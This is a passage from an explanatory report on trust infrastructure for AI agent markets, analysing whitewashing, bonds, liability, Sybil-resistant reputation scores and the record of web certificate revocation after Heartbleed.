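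Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers therefore results from free names, and better behaviour won't remove it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) uses this argument to set out the attacks its own system must withstand. In practice, the burden on newcomers can be milder. For example, an eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and the Lisbon hotel could ask unknown agents to pay in advance.

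An entry fee for each name would also discourage whitewashing, but the same fee hurts some people more than others. If a rich player values money a hundredth as much as a poor one, deterring the rich player takes a fee a hundred times larger, which will keep the poor player out. For AI agents, a fee large enough to deter a well-funded fraud ring would probably be too much for a student with a small booking tool.

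Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one. A player with a bad record can't get a second pseudonym, and anyone without one attracts suspicion. The system restores full cooperation in the model and doesn't exclude the poor.

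However, it does not produce an accountable party. If the intermediary never learns which pseudonym belongs to whom, the hotel can shun a dishonest firm but can't sue it. Identity binding through a confidential register gives up some of that privacy so that a court can find the firm. Both methods require the intermediary to recognise the same person or company when it applies again, which is harder when someone can set up a new company cheaply.

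### When a good reputation becomes worth stealing with

In Friedman and Resnick's game, a cheat always gains the same amount. In practice, a booking agent with a good reputation handles more money than an unknown one, so it can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in a model of an agent that can abandon its identity. The model describes the agent's reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level, $F$, measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity, $M$, measures how much evidence supports them. Ten thousand perfect reviews give the same $F$ as ten, but a much higher $M$. Together, $F$ and $M$ determine $v(F,M)$, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent.

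The table gives the remaining symbols, with values that Gatta and colleagues use in one set of calculations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ | Fee earned honestly per unit of business | 0.06 |
| $\theta$ | Share of the business that the agent can steal | 0.7 |
| $\kappa^R$ | Fixed cost of starting again | 0.05 |
| $\kappa^S$ | Bond, as a share of the business | 0 to 0.3 |
| $a$ | Cost of tying up each unit of bond | 0.03 |
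| $\beta$ | Weight on next period's income relative to this period's | 0.9 |

In each period the agent either cheats or stays honest. If it cheats, it takes the loot, forfeits the bond, pays the reset cost and continues from a worse position, $R$:

$$V^{dev} = (\theta - \kappa^S)\,v - \kappa^R + \beta V(R).$$

If it stays honest, it collects its fee, bears the cost of the bond and chooses a quality of service $q$. Better service costs more, $c(q)$, but leads to a better reputation next period, $T(q)$:

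$$V^{cont} = f v - a\kappa^S v + \max_q \left[-c(q) + \beta V(T(q))\right].$$

Here $V$ is the value of playing as profitably as possible from then on. Gatta and colleagues call the difference $\Delta = V^{dev} - V^{cont}$ the temptation. Cheating is profitable when $\Delta > 0$.

Suppose, for simplicity, that reputation changes so slowly that it is practically fixed, and that there is no bond. An honest agent then earns $0.06v$ in every period, a discounted total of $0.6v$. A cheat gets $0.7v$ immediately, pays 0.05 to start again, and can expect about 0.005 in later income as a newcomer with a volume of 0.01. Cheating is therefore more profitable when $0.7v - 0.045$ exceeds $0.6v$, or when $v$ is above roughly 0.45, so only the more successful agents cheat.

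In this model, a better reputation gives an agent more to lose by cheating, but it also increases the amount the agent can steal. The second effect is larger if $\theta$ is greater than $f/(1-\beta)$, that is, if the agent can steal more per unit of business than it could ever earn honestly. Customers who treat a high score as proof of safety could then be entrusting the most money to the agents with the strongest reason to steal it.

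With a bond equal to a tenth of the business, honest work is worth $0.57v$ and theft about $0.6v - 0.045$, so cheating pays only if $v$ is above 1.5. Since $v$ cannot exceed 1, the bond removes the temptation entirely. This result depends heavily on lost future income, because in the simplified case a cheat who starts again remains a newcomer for ever. To make theft unprofitable within a single period, the bond would need to be about 61 percent of the business, even before counting the cost of good service. The right bond for a real market presumably lies between these two levels, depending on how fast a cheat can recover. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer and found that the simple formula becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

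They also compared a cheating agent that keeps its identity and takes a bad review with one that has to start from nothing. Cheating was generally worthwhile in more situations when the agent could keep its identity, because it also kept much of its track record. This is an argument for revocation, since an agent with ten thousand good reviews may survive one terrible one, but would have to start again if it lost the credential those reviews are attached to.

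### What bonds do to honest firms

A bond ties up an agent's money even when the agent behaves well, which reduces what it earns from honest work. If the bond is expensive enough to maintain, raising it can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show, for the simplified case, that raising the bond never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as tying up a unit of bond costs less than the fee on a unit of business. They leave higher costs for later work, but suspect that bonds that expensive could defeat their own purpose.

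A larger bond also never increases an honest agent's effort and may reduce it. The agent provides good service to attract more business, but extra bookings are less profitable if each one requires a larger deposit. The booking firm might then stop checking whether the rooms have air conditioning. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the deposit would help by lowering the cost of leaving the money there.

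Suppose the sub-agent's firm earns $100 a week and could steal $5,000 in customers' payments. If it did, it would pay $50 to reset its identity and earn nothing for ten weeks while it rebuilt its reputation. Ignoring discounting, cheating without a bond would cost it $1,050 and leave a profit of $3,950. If detection is certain, the bond must exceed $3,950 to make cheating unprofitable.

The model of Gatta and colleagues likewise assumes that every cheat pays the price, which is optimistic. Suppose the firm has an even chance of getting away with the theft at no cost. The bond, $B$, then has to satisfy

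$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B + 1{,}050) > 5{,}000,$$

so it must exceed $8,950. With a one in ten chance of detection, the firm would need to deposit more than $48,950, which is over nine years' income. Money spent on finding out who cheated may therefore do more good than a larger bond.

Keeping $8,950 on deposit costs about $8.60 a week at 5 percent a year. Losing the bond by mistake is a bigger worry. If an honest firm had a 1 percent chance of this each week, its expected loss would be $89.50 a week, or nearly all its income. Friedman and Resnick observed that a bond, unlike an entry fee, needs a central authority to decide when someone has broken the rules. An honest firm would be unwise to leave a large bond with an authority it did not trust. The Lisbon dispute would be as hard for a central authority to judge as for an issuer asked to revoke.

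Customers can also limit how much the firm could steal. If nobody let the firm hold more than $1,050, theft would not pay even without a bond, provided detection was certain. With an even chance of detection, the limit would be $525. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score sets no such limit by itself, so software that turns scores directly into payments can put any amount at risk. Escrow has a similar effect to a limit, since a third party holds the money until the work is done. ERC-8183, a draft standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, uses escrow and has an evaluator approve or refund the payment. But the hotel and the traveller then both depend on the evaluator, who may also have something to gain.

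All these calculations assume that reputation reflects real conduct. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that posting a fake review in one public registry typically costs less than six cents, which makes that assumption optimistic.

### Liability, insurance and shared blame

Under legal liability, a firm posts no deposit and pays only after somebody has proved a claim against it. Honest firms therefore keep their capital, and the court can award the full loss even if it is far larger than anyone foresaw. But claims across borders are slow and can easily cost more than the amount owed, for example when the claim is for an unpaid hotel bill.

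The threat of a lawsuit is also limited by what the defendant owns. A firm with $1,000 in the bank loses at most $1,000 whether the court awards $5,000 or $5 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the example, even if a judgment were certain, it would raise the cost of cheating only from $1,050 to $2,050, assuming the stolen $5,000 is somewhere the court can't reach. A bond avoids this problem by collecting the money first. A firm with only $1,000 can't deposit the required $3,950, so the bond protects customers by keeping that firm out of the market.

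Insurance would let a small firm promise more than it owns. It would also ensure that victims receive something, and an insurer that expected to pay for mistakes would have reason to inspect an agent before covering it. However, Friedman and Resnick note that insurance brings moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else pays. Insurers try to limit this by charging careless customers more, but they need a record of past losses to do so. A new agent has none, so its owner would probably pay extra, which amounts to paying dues again.

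Insurance policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud, so insurance suits accidents such as the fourteen nights better than the theft of $5,000. Bonds suit clear theft better than disputed accidents, so a sensible scheme for booking agents would probably need both.

Dividing responsibility weakens liability further. Suppose a developer could prevent a $5,000 loss by spending $2,000 on better testing. It should do so, but if the law splits the loss equally between user, deployer and developer, the testing saves the developer only $1,667, so it has no financial reason to act. Making each party liable for the whole loss helps the victim, who can sue whichever one has money, and the parties can agree among themselves who will finally bear it. Such agreements work between companies that negotiate contracts, but they protect a traveller less well if he clicked "accept" on terms that put the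 entire risk on the user.

### Companies run by agents

Another idea is to give the agent its own legal status. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the legal debate, includes a proposal to give agents limited legal personhood so that they could make contracts and take responsibility for their conduct. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, describe one version called an "A-corp", a company that humans would create and own but only agents would operate. In August 2026 the Argentine Congress was considering a bill of this kind from President Javier Milei. Delaware had introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July.

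If agents had legal personhood, a hotel dealing with an agent-run company would know whom to sue for breach of contract, and the company could owe taxes and duties like any other. Businesses might then be more willing to deal with agents. But Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary, since existing liability and company law can already hold the people behind agents responsible. They also warn that owners could escape liability by shifting it to the agent.

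The arithmetic above makes the objection look strong. An owner could set up a company with $1,000, let its agent collect $5,000 from customers, take out the money and let the company fail. The hotel would have a valid claim, but the company would have no money to pay it. The owner could then form another company, which would make incorporation another way to buy a cheap pseudonym.

Ordinary companies already offer some of these opportunities. Agent-run companies might make the problem worse if one program could form and run hundreds at once, with no human director to hold responsible. Minimum capital requirements or compulsory insurance would reduce the danger, as would a rule making owners liable if they had stripped the company of money. The first two are again bonds and insurance, with the same costs to small entrants. The third makes a human responsible again, so it is unclear what the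 agent's legal personality would add.

### Why issuers would join, and why they might not revoke

Someone still has to run the registers and issue the credentials. Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms could extend the login services they already provide. Hadfield and colleagues describe a registry that would give each agent a pseudonymous identifier and could trace the agent to the responsible person when necessary. Depending on the risk, a hotel dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or request more details. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could begin without new legislation.

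Optional checks keep costs down but still give early adopters little benefit. Friedman and Resnick's treatment of newcomers suggests a remedy. A hotel could demand full payment in advance from unregistered agents and let registered ones pay on arrival. It could do this without waiting for other hotels, and registration would immediately benefit any traveller who disliked paying early.

Getting an issuer to revoke credentials is harder when the agents' owners are its paying customers. Suppose an issuer has 10,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a year. Revoking a dishonest customer's credential costs the issuer $1,000 a year. Ignoring complaints could cost it $10 million a year if relying parties found out and rejected all its credentials. On these figures, the issuer should revoke if it thinks the chance of that is greater than one in 10,000.

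Relying parties may not carry out the threat. A hotel that rejected every credential from this issuer would turn away thousands of honest customers, and the larger the issuer, the more business the hotel would lose. The issuer also has less reason to revoke the credentials of a large customer. If one platform provided a fifth of the issuer's revenue, revoking its credentials would cost the issuer $2 million a year, so revocation would pay only if the issuer saw at least a one in five chance of general rejection. Companies that sold trust seals to websites had much the same conflict of interest, and their seals were a poor guide to which sites deserved trust.

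An issuer that worries mainly about lawsuits will also tend to delay revoking credentials. A customer who wrongly loses a credential knows whom to sue and may have lost a whole business, but the people harmed by a credential that should have been revoked earlier are scattered, and many never learn that the issuer had been warned.

Issuers would have more reason to revoke dishonest customers if they had to pay for harm that occurs after they receive good evidence of misconduct. Suppose a dishonest firm pays the issuer $1,000 in fees and its next theft would cost the issuer $5,000. The issuer would then save money by revoking the firm if another theft is more than 20 percent likely. This rule could also make issuers too quick to revoke, particularly when a customer's fees are too small to justify an investigation. Issuers would therefore also need some liability for wrongful revocation, and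 a court or arbitrator would have to decide what counts as good evidence. Charging hotels instead of agents for the service would end issuers' dependence on agents' fees, but issuers might then favour hotels in disputes.

A public register would not depend on customers' fees in the same way. In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner circulated a draft AI AGENT Act, under which agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC would keep a list of trusted providers that met basic privacy and security standards. The draft would also direct the national standards institute to develop credentials that expire and can be revoked, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it does not require providers to use them. They propose making registration conditional on their use. That would give providers a reason to adopt revocable credentials,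 though the FTC would still need the staff and political backing to remove a large company from its list.

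## Theory of reputation scores: what they need and how fake raters defeat them

The Lisbon hotel could learn from a public register that a provider meets basic standards, but not how the provider's agents tend to behave. For that, the hotel would want a reputation score, a summary of past conduct that helps it decide whether to accept the sub-agent's next booking.

### What a usable score needs

A score is useful only if it describes something that will still be there next time, so it is of no use for a firm that can whitewash its record. The hotel also needs evidence that each rating comes from a real transaction. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes a reporting system in which an agent's callers regularly submit signed totals: how many calls they made, how many succeeded, and how the calls did on quality, speed, cost and risk. The agent that received the calls can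 confirm how many there were. This catches a caller who invents calls to a stranger, but two accomplices can confirm each other's invented calls, and the confirmation doesn't show whether a call went well.

Ratings must also be comparable. One agent might log delays in seconds and another in milliseconds, and "translation" could mean translating languages or chemical formulas. Krishanamachari and Rajesh therefore prescribe units and a shared list of tasks. These rules help, but an agent that rebooks stranded families will still score lower than one that makes easy bookings, even if it is better at its job.

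Raters need a reason to report at all, and to report truthfully, because much of the benefit goes to other hotels. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose ranking regular reporters slightly higher and auditing 1 to 5 percent of caller-agent pairings in each period. If audits examine 2 percent of lies and expose every one they examine, the penalty must be more than fifty times the liar's gain to deter lying. A lower ranking is hardly that severe a penalty for someone who can register again.

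The scored party also needs a way to contest errors, as it would if an issuer revoked its credential. Designers of automated systems can easily leave this out. In *AgentValve*, the payment protocol mentioned earlier, a buyer's complaint permanently reduces the trust that supported the payment, and the seller's own feedback cannot restore it.

### What the score is about

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model, a harness that turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. An operator can replace any of these overnight and keep the agent's name, so it isn't obvious what the good reviews under that name refer to.

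Scoring the model would pool the conduct of every firm that uses it, so one careless firm's poor instructions could lower the score for thousands of careful firms. The hotel would also learn little about the agent it is dealing with, which has its own tools and permissions.

Scoring the instance is more precise, but operators can copy instances. If a copy inherits the original's score, an operator can build one excellent record, make a hundred copies and have each steal once. If every copy starts from nothing, an honest firm that adds capacity can't carry its reputation over to the new instances. Merging causes a similar problem, because an instance with a thousand good reviews can absorb one with ten terrible reviews and barely change its average.

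A change of model is even harder to detect. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 bookings and botched 1 percent of them, and its operator then installs a cheaper model that botches 5 percent. After another 500 bookings, the agent's overall error rate is only 1.2 percent. Krishanamachari and Rajesh give recent conduct more weight and suggest halving a record's weight every one to seven days. In their simulations, a shorter half-life demoted a deteriorating agent sooner but made the rankings less steady. A shorter half-life also helps a thief who waits, because with a half-life of seven days, a four-week-old theft counts only a sixteenth as much as a new booking.

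The operator is a better subject for a score because it usually stays the same when the model changes and can do something about bad behaviour. But a large operator's score averages over many products and customers, so it can hide one bad agent or penalise everybody for one dishonest user. Scoring the principal would separate a traveller who never turns up from other customers of the same product. But it would also blame the traveller for the software's mistakes, and the score would follow the person from one agent to the next, which carries risks.

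A reputation system should probably keep one record for the operator and a separate one for each version of the agent, with a visible break whenever the model changes. Someone would have to verify the version, because an operator with a good record has an incentive not to disclose a switch to a cheaper model.

### Why fake raters are hard to exclude

Even when the subject of a score is well chosen, the raters might all be the same person. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a logically centralised authority, one party can always pose as many, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination". For example, a computing puzzle limits the number of identities only if everyone has similar computers and has to solve the puzzle at the same time. Otherwise, someone with a large data centre can solve it for thousands of fakes. *A Survey of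 Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification works only if the authority gives each entity exactly one identity, which is itself difficult.

If nobody can guarantee that each participant has only one identity, the score itself has to withstand fakes. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied which scores can withstand them on a fixed graph. Each node is a participant, and an arrow from one node to another shows how much the first participant trusts the second. A reputation function computes scores from the graph. Traupman explains that such a function is symmetric if relabelling the nodes leaves reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of arrows matters.

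An attacker can split its node into any number of nodes, draw any arrows it likes between them, and divide among them the trust it gives to and receives from others. But it cannot create an arrow that starts at an honest participant. Cheng and Friedman proved that under these conditions no symmetric function is Sybilproof, except useless ones such as a function that gives everybody the same score.

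The argument is short if "Sybilproof" means that an attacker cannot use fakes to tie with someone who previously ranked above it. Suppose the attacker ranks below the best seller in the market. It can replicate the whole market by creating a fake counterpart of every participant and copying every arrow. The attacker then owns a fake that occupies the same position in the replica as the best seller does in the original. A symmetric function cannot distinguish the two markets, so it gives that fake the same score as the best seller.

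The replica is no use if the score depends on who is asking, because a copy of the buyer is not the one asking. Cheng and Friedman therefore also studied asymmetric functions, which compute scores from one participant's viewpoint, and found conditions under which those based on paths and flows are Sybilproof. The standard example is maximum flow, which treats each arrow as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. The seller's score is the largest amount that could flow from the buyer to the seller.

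Any flow that reaches one of the attacker's nodes has to enter through arrows from honest participants. The same flow would still fit through those arrows if the attacker's nodes were merged back into one. So no fake can score higher than the attacker would have scored without fakes, however the attacker routes trust through them or divides it among them.

This prevents the attacker from inflating its own score, but the attacker can still change the ranking. Suppose a buyer's only path to a rival seller runs through the attacker. The attacker can split into one node that receives the buyer's trust and another that trusts the rival, with no arrow between them, which leaves its own score unchanged and reduces the rival's to zero. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for systems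 such as file sharing, where participants do work for one another.

### Ten fakes and three honest buyers

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are honest buyers. Ana trusts Ben and Cleo with €100 each, and Ben trusts Ana and Cleo with €100 each. Cleo trusts Ana and Ben with €90 each and one seller with €20. Only Cleo has used the seller, and she gave it three stars out of five. The seller then creates ten fake raters. Each fake gives the seller five stars and places all its trust in the seller, and the seller divides its trust equally among the fakes.

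An average of the stars rises from 3 to 53/11, or about 4.8.

EigenTrust, a 2003 method for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to raters whom others trust. In a simplified version, a token wanders around the graph. At each move it follows an arrow with probability $\alpha$, choosing among arrows in proportion to trust, and otherwise jumps to a starting point. A participant's score is the share of time that the token spends there. The scores $x$ satisfy

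$$x = \alpha P^{\top}x + (1-\alpha)v,$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of participant $i$'s trust that goes to $j$, and $v$ gives the probability of each starting point. If a participant trusts nobody, the token simply jumps. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the seller's scores are as follows.

| Type of score | Without fakes | With ten fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average stars | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| EigenTrust-style, every participant an equally likely start | 8% | 39% |
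| EigenTrust-style, always starting from Ana | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Maximum flow from Ana | €20 | €20 |

When every starting point is equally likely, the token often starts at a fake, which sends it to the seller. Starting only from Ana prevents this, but the seller's score still triples because a token that arrives through Cleo then circulates between the seller and its fakes. In this case, a hundred fakes would raise the score no more than one would.

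Maximum flow stays at €20 however many fakes the seller creates, because Cleo's €20 is the only trust any honest buyer has placed in the seller or its fakes. The seller can raise the flow only by getting honest buyers to place more trust in it or its fakes. If it tricked Ben into trusting a fake with €50, Ana's score for the seller would rise to €70. A flow score therefore protects Ana against invented people but not against her real friends' mistakes.

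### Scoring by use and performance

Krishanamachari and Rajesh's AgentRank-UC algorithm runs the wandering-token calculation twice. One run uses how often agents call one another and produces a usage score, $x$. The other also uses how well the calls went and produces a competence score, $y$. The final score is proportional to $x^p y^{1-p}$, where $p$ sets the balance between the two, so an agent has to do reasonably well on both to rank highly.

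AgentRank-UC was tested in a simulated market containing a ring of five to ten mediocre agents that mostly called one another. The ring received 14 to 17 percent of the total score when the ranking used only usage, and 11 to 12 percent under AgentRank-UC. Ranking by competence alone limited the ring most, to 8 to 9 percent.

However, the simulated ring does not seem to have misreported the outcomes of its calls. It inflated the number of calls, but the program drew the outcomes from each agent's true ability. A real ring would report that every call had gone perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that performance data can offset fake popularity, but not what happens when the performance data are fake too.

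The mathematical guarantee is also weak. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that a ring's share of the usage score cannot exceed $\alpha + (1-\alpha)v_S$, where $v_S$ is the probability that the token starts inside the ring. If ten of 100 agents are fake, all starting points are equally likely and $\alpha = 0.85$, that limit is 86.5 percent, and it rises as the ring adds members. They also bound the combined score, assuming that the ring can't inflate its competence. If usage and competence count equally and the ring has a tenth of the competence score, this bound only limits the ring to less than about 89 percent of the total.

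### Scoring from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments instead of reviews as evidence of trust. Suppose Ana and Ben have both paid the same weather service, and Ben has also paid a translation service. Trust can then flow from Ana through the weather service and Ben to the translation service, and the size of each payment limits the flow. A fake buyer can join such a path only by paying the weather service real money. If an attacker spends $m$ dollars at honest sellers, its score cannot exceed $m$, however many fakes it creates.

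The score has three versions. Suppose Ana has paid the weather service $4, Ben has paid $8 each to the weather service and the translator, and Cleo has paid $1 to each. Plain maximum flow gives the translator a score of 4, because all the trust must pass through Ana's $4 payment. The summed version lets Ben and Cleo each draw on a separate copy of that $4, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified version pools the two copies so that Ben can draw on both, which gives 8.

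Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026 through x402, a system for paying online services automatically. They calculated scores from 90 days of these payments and checked whether each buyer's next new seller ranked first. They then added a dishonest seller to the data and calculated the least it would have to spend to rank first, or in the top 25, for all the buyers in the test.

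| Ranking rule | Buyers whose next seller ranked first | Cost of ranking first for every buyer | Cost of reaching every top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of buyers who share a seller with the user | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicts purchases about as well as the usual recommendation method, counting buyers who share a seller, but costs 23 times as much to manipulate. It requires no new identities, deposits or reviews. If the attacker only wants to reach the top 25, manipulation costs about eleven times as much as under the usual method. Reaching the top 25 may be enough for the attacker if agents compare several sellers.

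The attack costs little in absolute terms. The buyers in the test had spent $41,331 in total, and ranking first for all of them costs a fifth of their spending over 90 days. An attacker who diverted more than that would still profit. Targeting only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, costs $291. The real cost might be lower, because Ramji and colleagues treat money paid to honest sellers as lost, although the attacker gets weather forecasts or computing time in return.

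The test covers only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data. Most of the others bought nothing in the following month, so there was no next purchase to predict. Predicting purchases also doesn't show which sellers are good, because a popular seller of bad data would do well on this measure, at least until its customers noticed.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already pays. In a market where the median payment is one cent, an attacker could run a cheap, useful service until Ana became a customer. Suppose she has paid it $1. Each fake can then pay $1 to that service and $1 to the seller the attacker wants to promote, and the attacker keeps both dollars. Under the summed and amplified formulas, each fake adds $1 to the promoted seller's score and costs about 3.4 cents in fees. Plain flow would still cap that seller's score at $1, but it gave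 tied scores for 78 percent of buyers, so it often can't help Ana choose between sellers.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the promoted seller, so it doesn't cover the case that worried Gatta and colleagues, in which a seller works honestly for a year and then cheats. Anduin treats several agents that pay from one address as one buyer, so shared wallets again raise the question of what is being scored.

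All four researchers did this work at Circle Research. Circle issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments, and would benefit if businesses felt safer letting agents pay one another. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and it should be feasible because the payments are on public blockchains.

### Limiting the money instead of the score

Since a score can be wrong, *AgentValve* limits how much money buyers can lose by relying on it. Participants trust one another up to fixed amounts, as in the example of the three buyers. Before Ana can pay a seller, software must find paths with enough unused trust to cover the payment. A program on the blockchain then checks the paths, transfers the money and reserves the trust so that no other payment can use it at the same time.

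Ana then reports the result. If she is satisfied, the program releases the reserved trust and adds the amount of the payment to her direct trust in the seller. If she complains, it permanently removes the reserved trust. If she doesn't report by a deadline, it releases the trust without adding any. At any moment, honest buyers could lose to dishonest sellers at most the total trust on arrows from honest participants to dishonest ones. In the example, the seller and its ten fakes could take €20 in total.

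The limit applies at any one time, not over a whole year. If Ana does not notice a fraud before the deadline, the seller can take the €20 again. The limit can also grow. After one satisfactory payment of €20, Ana could pay the seller €40, and after three satisfactory payments at the maximum, she could pay €160. A dishonest seller would therefore gain more by waiting to steal the fourth payment.

Dishonest buyers can do damage too, by making false complaints that destroy trust between honest participants. The protocol limits this damage to $H_{\max}-1$ times what the attackers have paid honest agents, where $H_{\max}$ is the maximum number of arrows allowed in a path. If paths can have up to ten arrows, each euro paid could destroy up to €9 of trust, and the attacker might get the euro back as a refund.

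Zhang, Luo and Kate, who designed the protocol, built a trust graph of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and added up to 10,000 fake ones. The amount at risk stayed the same under the protocol but grew in proportion to the number of fakes under two simple scores, based on the number or value of positive reviews. These results follow directly from the formulas, so they mainly show that the software works as designed.

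In tests of everyday use, 44 of 100 sampled payments were impossible because there wasn't enough trust between the buyer and the seller. Only 50 went through, even with the most generous limits on paths. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser artificial graphs, so the problem might ease as a market grows. Setting up a common payment cost 4 to 21 cents, which is reasonable for a hotel room but several times the one-cent median payment in Anduin's data.

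### The price for newcomers

A score that resists fakes can't give strangers unearned credit, because an attacker can collect it once for every fake. If each new identity starts with one point, a thousand fakes start with a thousand points. Despite this risk, AgentRank-UC gives every agent some chance of being a starting point, so that newcomers stay visible. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger share of that chance, which reduces the risk but also favours whoever can afford verification.

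Ramji and colleagues make the opposite choice. A new buyer knows no sellers through which trust could spread to others, so it gets no scores for anyone and might have to start with a list of approved sellers. A new seller has no score for a given buyer until someone who uses one of that buyer's sellers pays it. An excellent booking agent could therefore go unnoticed because nobody has tried it.

In AgentValve, a new seller pays a non-refundable fee, and a TrustRoot, a participant that everyone has agreed to trust, extends it the same amount of trust. A fraudster who pays €50 can therefore put only €50 of other people's money at risk, and cannot profit from the initial trust alone. An honest seller with a 6 percent margin would need about €830 in sales to recover the same fee. The fee is an example of the dues that Friedman and Resnick predicted, and the TrustRoots are a small central authority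 of the kind that Douceur thought necessary.

With identity binding, a reputation system could replace the fee with one free starting allowance per legal person, as long as owners couldn't collect more by forming new companies.

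## Field evidence on revocation: web certificates

AI agents' credentials are too new to have a long record of revocation on the open internet, but website certificates have one. There are hundreds of millions of these certificates, the parties involved share no administrator, and researchers have measured how often revocation works.

When a browser opens a secure page, the website presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. Issuers, called certificate authorities, include companies such as GoDaddy and the non-profit Let's Encrypt. Before signing, an issuer usually asks the applicant to prove control of the domain, for example by posting data there. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted issuers' root certificates. A root certificate signs intermediate certificates, which sign websites' certificates, and the browser checks this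 chain back to a root. An ordinary certificate shows who controls the domain but not whether the business is honest. Anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers are notified that it has been revoked.

For a revocation to work, the site's administrator has to request it, the issuer has to publish it and the browser has to check for it. Each of these steps has failed at times.

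### Heartbleed and the missing requests

In April 2014, Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, showed how often administrators request revocation when they should. An attacker could send a server a one-byte message, claim that it was about 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including the private key. OpenSSL kept no record of such messages, so administrators had to assume that someone had their key. They needed to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

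Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, used roughly weekly scans of the internet to follow certificates for the million most popular domains. They identified 107,712 certificates that Heartbleed might have exposed. Three weeks after the flaw was announced, administrators had replaced 27 percent of them and revoked less than 13 percent. By then only about a tenth of the certificates were still on vulnerable servers, so most administrators had fixed the software without replacing or revoking their certificates.

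Even those who got a new certificate often left the old one valid. Among replacements that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed, 60 percent of the old certificates had not been revoked, and 4 percent of the new ones reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless. In *Certificate revocation*, Mutton (2014) counted more than 80,000 revocations in the first week but warned that a thief could keep using any stolen certificate that its owner had replaced without revoking it. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020.

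People seem to have caused the delay. Revocations fell every weekend, although 95 percent of issuers' revocation lists were less than a day old when Zhang and colleagues downloaded them. Some administrators may have decided that nobody had stolen their key, and the scans can't show whether they were right. Revocation also cost money. StartCom issued certificates for free but charged $24.90 to revoke one, and a wave of Heartbleed revocations added an estimated $400,000 a month to another issuer's bandwidth bill because browsers had to download much longer lists.

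### Which browsers checked

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) followed 5.1 million valid website certificates through 74 scans between October 2013 and March 2015. By the end, issuers had revoked more than 8 percent of the unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1 percent, close to the 1.29 percent that *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites for periods without a mass revocation. Less than 1 percent of the certificates that websites were still presenting had been revoked, so the main danger came from thieves using certificates that the real sites had stopped using.

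To test whether browsers detect revoked certificates, Liu and colleagues created their own root certificate and installed it on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They then set up 244 test cases, in which they revoked different certificates in the chain or made the issuer's revocation information unavailable.

No browser passed every test in its default settings, and no mobile browser checked for revocation. Chrome on a Mac checked only "extended validation" certificates, whose issuers investigate applicants more thoroughly. For ordinary certificates, Firefox checked the revocation status of the website's certificate but not of the intermediate certificates above it. Android's browsers requested a statement of the certificate's status but opened the page even when the statement was marked "revoked".

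These results describe browsers from 2015, but they help explain the behaviour after Heartbleed. Administrators argued that revoking certificates was pointless because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers defended not checking on the grounds that administrators rarely revoked.

### Why browsers accepted silence

A browser could download the issuer's whole list of revoked certificates, which in one case was 76 megabytes, or check a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which took under a kilobyte. If the issuer didn't answer, the standard defined the certificate's status as "undetermined" but did not specify what the browser should do. In the tests, every browser except Internet Explorer then accepted the website's certificate.

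Browser makers had commercial reasons for this choice. A user who can't open a page will blame the browser, especially if a less careful browser opens it. Refusing to connect when the check failed would also have made a browser's reliability depend on hundreds of issuers' servers and made those servers attractive targets for attack. *TLS hardening* (2014) mentions Wi-Fi hotspots as another place where the check fails and the browser connects anyway. Many hotspots block other traffic until the user signs in, so a browser that required an answer might never reach the sign-in page.

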